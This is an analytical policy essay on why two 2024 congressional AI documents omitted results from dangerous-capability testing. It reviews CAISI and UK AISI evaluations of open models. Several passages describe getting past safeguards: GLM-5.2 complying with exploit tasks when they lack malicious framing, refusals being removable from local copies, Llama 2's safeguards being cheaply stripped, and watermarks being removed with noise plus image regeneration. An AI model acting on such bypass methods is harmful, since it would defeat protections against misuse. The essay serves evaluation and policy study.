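The last column of the grid never includes restricting models. OpenAI had judged that o1 could help only experts. Even if o1 had been an open model and its help had been enough to make a weapon, the grid's response would have been controls on materials or no action. NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration of the process, but it shows that a government can decide before any attack which worrying findings would justify restricting models and which would not.

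### For and against waiting

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the task force's approach on the Lawfare podcast. He contrasted rules that try to anticipate everything that could happen inside "the black box" with responding to problems after they occur, and said the second approach had informed the House report. Alliance for the Future's *House AI Task Force Signals Bright Future for Open Source, Little Tech* also praised the report's commitment to evidence.

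The best argument on their side is that someone can imagine a catastrophe involving almost any general-purpose technology, so a regulator who acts on imagined harms will restrict technologies according to how imaginative their critics are. The drawbacks of restriction would start immediately. NTIA thought that banning open weights would cut off much of the research needed to find out how dangerous they are. It also pointed out that if other countries kept releasing open models, the risks would persist whatever the United States did.

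The best argument against waiting is that, as NTIA itself warned, the evidence needed to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model's release. By then, restricting that model would do little, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them. Mistral AI, a French developer, released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

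The size of the possible harm also matters. Suppose that holding back a model for a few months of testing costs $1 billion, and that the testing would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of that disaster is above 0.1%. An experiment with a few hundred volunteers could neither demonstrate nor rule out a risk that small. Defenders of the standard are therefore right to object that the same arithmetic would justify delaying any product that someone can imagine causing a trillion-dollar disaster.

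It is reasonable to demand good evidence before banning a model, but much harder to defend demanding it before requiring a test, because the test is how anyone would get the evidence. NTIA drew this distinction. It opposed restricting weights for the time being, but it wanted the government to decide which models should be tested before their weights became widely available, and to publish the results as far as possible. The task force's warning about "undue burdens" doesn't settle whether a testing requirement would be one.

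### CAISI's tests of open models

CAISI, the renamed federal institute, has since tested several open models from Chinese developers. Its 2025 study of DeepSeek compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also open. In November 2025, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

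The lag was shorter for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall abilities comparable to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. A few comparisons between different models can't establish that the lag is shrinking. But a government that waits to act until it sees a dangerous skill in a closed model may have only a few months before people can download a model with the same skill.

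CAISI tested models' hacking ability with two main benchmarks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |
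| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |

The closed models were better at hacking, but CAISI tested them with their developers' system-level safeguards switched off, while the public versions keep them on. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safeguards. It refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI gave it without openly malicious framing. Anyone running the model on their own computers could also remove its refusals altogether, and CAISI did not test such a version.

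The biology results don't settle the task force's question. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested. But CAISI measured only whether the models complied and how much relevant detail they gave, not whether the answers were correct, so a long, confident and wrong answer would score as dangerous. CAISI also didn't measure uplift.

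The evidence on hacking is stronger. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) had Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in only one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%.

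UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial network access. The simulated network had no active defenders and didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than in CAISI's own report. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best models did in about 20 of the 41 cases.

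The two institutes published these results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and four days before its planned deadline for releasing the weights. Testers can therefore find evidence of a dangerous capability while a developer could still keep a model closed. Acting on that evidence is harder because a US rule against releasing weights might not have stopped Moonshot, which is a Chinese company. NTIA had warned of this limit in 2024.

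## What took the place of test findings, and why

The four senators gave more than a quarter of their roadmap's policy chapters to supporting innovation and less than a tenth to AI risks. The House task force wrote no chapter on the dangers of frontier models. Most of its fifteen chapters cover a policy area or economic sector, such as privacy, agriculture or finance. But its chapter on telling real images and recordings from fakes includes technical results, so a general distaste for technical detail can't explain what the task force left out.

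### Money, bills and uses of AI in the roadmap

The roadmap's eight policy chapters run from page 5 to page 20. In the table below, a page shared by two chapters counts as half a page for each.

| Chapter | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting innovation | 4.5 | 28% |
| High-impact uses, including health | 3 | 19% |
| National security | 3 | 19% |
| Workforce | 1.5 | 9% |
| Transparency and copyright | 1.5 | 9% |
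| AI risks | 1.5 | 9% |
| Elections | 0.5 | 3% |
| Privacy and liability | 0.5 | 3% |

This somewhat understates the senators' attention to risk, because they put their passages on bioweapons, AGI and export controls under national security, and funding for the AI Safety Institute under innovation. But those passages fill less than a page, so counting them under AI risks would still leave that topic with far less space than innovation.

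The innovation chapter begins with the target of at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group also wanted emergency funding to help close the gap between that target and current spending. It listed twelve priorities for the funding, including chip design, robotics, prize competitions, smart cities and better software for the office that enforces export controls. Only one of the twelve mentions testing AI systems, and that item also includes money for overdue maintenance of NIST's buildings.

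A separate list of defense priorities also has twelve items. Besides the NNSA's testing tools and work on CBRN threats, it includes safeguards against dangerous synthetic materials and pathogens. Nearly everything else on it would help the armed forces use AI, for instance to schedule repairs or share data from sensors.

The senators also promoted six pending Senate bills. One would give researchers across the country shared access to AI computing resources, and two would fund prize competitions. The other three cover small-business loans for software, statistics on automation and gaps in financial regulation. One of the prize competition bills, the Future of AI Innovation Act, had Senator Young among its sponsors. It would also have written the AI Safety Institute into law, but the roadmap cites only its section on prizes.

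For workers, the senators recommend retraining, and they favor a bill that would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics track the jobs that automation destroys and creates. Health care takes up most of a page, and the requests there range from medical research data to how Medicare pays for AI. The elections chapter is short but was the most urgent, since the country would vote that November. It urges companies to watermark AI-generated election material and guard against false content before the election. Miller and colleagues reported that Schumer had said earlier in May that Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota was almost ready to move on rules for AI in elections.

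The senators give little evidence on these subjects either. Apart from sums of money, the only statistic in the policy chapters is that the jobs of three million American workers depend on digital trade, and the senators cite no source for it. They don't estimate how many jobs AI might replace or how often medical AI makes mistakes.

### Sectors and the military in the House report

Four chapters of the House report cover parts of the economy: agriculture, health care, financial services and small business. Others cover the government's own use of AI, education and work, privacy, civil rights, intellectual property, energy, and whether federal law should override state law.

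Counting first and last pages, the national security chapter (pages 39 to 53) fills 15 of the report's 253 numbered pages, or 5.9%. Content authenticity (pages 137 to 153) fills 17 pages, or 6.7%. The chapter on open models fills seven (2.8%), and the passage on evaluating AI systems fills three (1.2%). Using the higher published total of 273 pages would lower each share by at most half a percentage point.

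Percentages alone can mislead because the two documents differ so much in length. The 4% of the House task force report on open models and evaluation filled ten pages and cited sources, while the 9% of the Senate roadmap's policy chapters on AI risks filled a page and a half.

The national security chapter is mostly about the military's adoption of AI and competition with China, though it was a natural place for results on weapons and hacking. The Washington Times (2024) highlighted its call for "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, and its request that the House Armed Services Committee take the lead in holding hearings. Both concern weapons the United States chooses to build, whereas Gryphon, RAND and OpenAI had been studying whether a chatbot would help someone else build a weapon.

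The senators' national security chapter has a similar slant. It covers AI careers in the military, security clearances and the use of AI against fentanyl trafficking. It also includes a request to assess the risks of AGI, directly before one about space debris. The choice of guests may have contributed to this. Of the 21 experts at the ninth Insight Forum, on national security, nine worked for companies, including the military contractors Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI, and a tenth ran the aerospace industry's trade association. Charlie McMillan, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, also attended and could have discussed testing models for weapons knowledge. The senators' summary of that forum mentions drones, fighter jets and China's investments, but no tests of AI models.

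### Deepfake detectors and watermarks

In its chapter on content authenticity, the House task force reports that tools for detecting AI-generated content range in accuracy from 20% to 98%. It also cites experiments in which researchers removed watermarks, the hidden signals that mark a file as AI-made.

The accuracy range is weaker evidence than it looks. On a test with equal numbers of real and fake images, guessing would score 50%. A detector that scored 20% would be useful, because reversing its answers would make them right 80% of the time. The low figure therefore probably comes from a different kind of test, such as one consisting mostly of fakes unlike those the detector had learned from. If so, the two ends of the range don't show how much better one detector is than another.

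An editor who knows only that a detector is 98% accurate can trust its flags far too much. Suppose the detector is right about 98% of real images and 98% of fakes, and a newspaper uses it on 10,000 photographs from readers, 100 of them fake. The detector catches 98 of the fakes but also flags 198 real photographs, so two-thirds of the photographs it flags are real.

The watermark experiments support their conclusions better. A single successful removal refutes a developer's claim that nobody can remove its watermark, so the number of trials hardly matters. One method is to add random noise to a picture and have an image model rebuild it without the hidden signal. But removing one watermark doesn't prove that every other watermark would fail.

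Researchers had similarly shown that they could cheaply remove Llama 2's safeguards. The task force used such experiments in its discussion of watermarks but cited no test in its finding on open models, where the Llama 2 work was directly relevant.

The range covers many detectors without giving a result for any one of them, so on its own it would fall just short of level 4 on the five-level scale. It is still more specific than the task force's statements about weapons. Part of the reason may be that politicians are obvious targets for deepfakes and know from personal experience why a fake recording of a candidate matters, though this is a guess.

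### Seven explanations and what they predict

Several explanations could account for the missing test findings, and more than one may be right. Considering what else the documents would contain if each were true can help tell them apart.

| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Both documents had to win agreement | Little evidence on any disputed subject |
| Committees divided up the work | Chapters that match committees, and no chapter on general dangers |
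| The findings came too late | Older findings present, newer ones missing |
| The tests were inconclusive | Uncertain results missing on other subjects too |
| The best evidence was secret | Public findings present, with unusually specific requests beside them |
| Industry shaped the texts | Reassuring findings present, alarming ones missing |
| The authors cared more about present harms | Technical evidence on existing harms, little on future ones |

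The need for agreement explains the roadmap well but the House report less well. The roadmap was meant to list requests that both parties could accept, and it gives almost no evidence for any of them. DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) calls the House report "consensus-driven", but the task force's twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats still agreed to print results about detectors.

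Disagreement seems to have affected what the task force recommended more than which facts it reported. In the responses that Iyer and Hendrix collected, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute complained that the report "completely punts" on whether federal law should override state AI laws. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who also favors light regulation, thought the same discussion highlighted the benefits of a national framework. So the task force could discuss a disputed subject without settling it. It could have treated the GPT-4 experiment the same way, by reporting the result and leaving open what Congress should do about it.

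Committee boundaries explain how the House report is divided. It has chapters on agriculture, small business and financial services, and the House has a committee for each. In the Senate, according to Miller and colleagues, Schumer said there would be no waiting for "one huge comprehensive plan" and that different committees would turn the roadmap into bills. Neither chamber has a committee specifically for a single product that might help with pathogens, hacking and deception. But the House Science Committee oversees NIST, and the task force gave three pages to evaluation, which still contained no test findings.

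Publication dates explain very little of the absence of test findings. The senators had 14 months to read the GPT-4 system card and more than three months to read about the RAND and OpenAI experiments. Only o1's results came too late to be expected in the House report. Political timing may have mattered more. Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) noted that the House report came out just before Republicans took full control of Congress and the White House. Members who wanted the report to be useful in 2025 had a reason to avoid subjects associated with Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had promised to repeal. This is speculation, though, and the Democrats on the task force would have had to agree to avoid those subjects.

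The House drafters printed a range from 20% to 98% for detectors, so they did not leave out inconclusive results as a rule. It is more plausible that they left out inconclusive results with no clear practical use. Unreliable detectors are a reason not to depend on them, but a null result from a small experiment supports neither restricting chatbots nor ignoring the danger, so a drafter might have seen no use for it. Still, the task force was itself judging inconclusive research when it found "limited evidence" for restricting open models. One sentence on what the two experiments had found, and what they were too small to rule out, would have made that judgment easier to check.

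Secret evidence is the hardest explanation to test. If senators had learned more in their classified briefing than they could print, some of their requests might be more specific than their public reasons justify. Their request for NNSA "testbeds and model evaluation tools" seems to fit, because little of the published testing covered nuclear weapons, but it could also have come from Biden's executive order, which had already told the Energy Department to develop such tools in similar words. Secrecy also doesn't explain why the public findings are missing. The senators asked the executive branch to share the results of its AI studies "in a timely fashion", which suggests they weren't getting them as quickly as they wanted.

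### How much industry had to do with it

Companies certainly had access, as they employed 15 of the 31 guests at the first Insight Forum. They were probably also pleased that the senators' roadmap called for a regime for managing AI risks that would protect "proprietary information" and transparency rules that would not "inhibit innovation". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) said that the House findings "closely align" with the Chamber's own call for risk-based rules tailored to each sector. But a business lobby would welcome a report that suited it whether or not the lobby had influenced the report.

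The missing test findings are poor evidence of industry influence, because authors choosing evidence to suit industry would have left out only the alarming results. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would have welcomed RAND's null result in a congressional document. The senators could have put it beside their sentence on bioweapons, and the House task force could have used it to support its finding on open models, but neither did.

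AI companies may have preferred no discussion of catastrophe at all, and the texts don't rule that out. But the companies weren't united. OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves paid for and published some of the most worrying results. Their representatives left those results out of their written statements to the eighth forum, so the senators may have missed the results without anyone asking for them to be removed.

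Signs of industry influence are easier to see in other parts of the House report. Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty was surprised to find competition policy in an appendix, as a subject for future work. She also criticized the task force for leaving the courts to decide whether AI companies can train on other people's work without paying. The largest AI companies have an interest in both subjects, but the task force may simply have been unable to agree on them.

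### A preference for harms that already exist

The last explanation fits the House report best. The task force gave technical evidence about deepfakes, which were already being used for fraud, and it wanted Congress to concentrate on "demonstrable" harms. It also heard from people who study such harms. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, said she had spoken to the task force, along with Damon Hewitt, Amanda Ballantyne and Sorelle Friedler. The task force cites Friedler's brief on the limits of red-teaming. None of the fifteen reactions mentions a similar meeting with anyone who tests frontier models, though there may have been one.

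The preference is less clear in the roadmap, where the senators gave more space to innovation than to any harm. But one of their most important requests, the clause on pre-deployment evaluation, may owe as much to concern about existing harms such as biased lending software as to concern about catastrophic risks such as pathogens. Only the summary of the fourth forum, on uses such as lending, housing and criminal justice, mentions testing AI systems before deployment. Some participants there wanted tests to detect effects on civil rights and public safety. The summary of the eighth forum, on catastrophic risks, doesn't mention testing.

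"Pre-deployment evaluation" can describe a bank testing its software for bias or a laboratory testing a chatbot for weapons knowledge. Senators could support the phrase without deciding which kind of test they meant, which may help explain why the clause included no results from frontier models.

### What critics wanted and how the authors answered

Civil-society groups, including the AI Now Institute, responded to the roadmap with a "shadow report" that criticized the influence of large technology companies. Earlier that month, Schumer had told a technology conference that innovation was his "North Star", but that the forums had also established broad agreement that AI needed guardrails. Guardrails were needed, he argued, because harm to economic security or civil rights would "limit AI's potential". Similarly, he said deepfakes could "stunt the growth of AI" if they destroyed people's trust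 in election results.

Schumer presents safeguards as a way to keep people willing to use AI, much as the House task force hoped that better evaluation would encourage adoption. This argument gives a legislator little reason to publicize a test in which a model helped plan an attack. Someone who wanted the public to trust AI might reasonably prefer to fund better testing and say little about the results so far. There is no sign that Schumer reasoned this way about any particular finding.

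The House report received a warmer response, at least from the people Iyer and Hendrix quoted. Eleven of the fifteen reactions came from people concerned mainly with existing harms, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to journalism. Three came from supporters of light regulation and one from the Center for AI Policy, which focuses on catastrophic risks. Six of the fifteen people had attended Insight Forums the year before. The reactions weren't gathered through a survey, and the editors had requested some of them, so the numbers don't measure general opinion.

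Critics who wanted more attention to present harms thought the task force described the problems well but did too little about them. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute called the report "heavily tipped in favor of AI adoption and acceleration". Several civil rights groups wanted legislation, and Wiley asked for regular testing of AI systems that decide who gets a mortgage or medical care.

Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a group concerned with children and technology, objected to the approach of regulating after the fact, sector by sector. She considered it "insufficient to address AI safety concerns" and wanted developers to build in safety from the start. She argued that Congress had waited with social media and the harms were now plain. She didn't extend this argument to weapons, where it would apply even more strongly because the first clear harm could be a catastrophe.

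The task force had anticipated complaints about its pace. Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* reported that the task force favored a light touch and "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework". Supporters of light regulation liked this approach for the same reasons Fazlullah disliked it. Castro praised the task force for relying on existing regulators and avoiding "sweeping mandates or untested ideas", and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute was pleased that it rejected "alarmist" scenarios of AI doom.

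Both sides of the debate over AI regulation supported the standard of demonstrable harm. Chilson liked it because it put real harms ahead of speculative ones. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed it because AI was "harming people right now" through discrimination and surveillance. They disagreed about how much to regulate, but a bipartisan task force could use the standard as common ground. Neither had much reason to ask for more on what a future model might do, so findings from tests for dangerous capabilities would have added little to what they were asking for.

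The Center for AI Policy had the clearest reason to complain, but its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, called the report a "landmark" and welcomed its acknowledgment that new capabilities had created some risks "truly new for AI". Neither he nor anyone else in the fifteen reactions asked which capabilities the task force meant or what tests had found about them.
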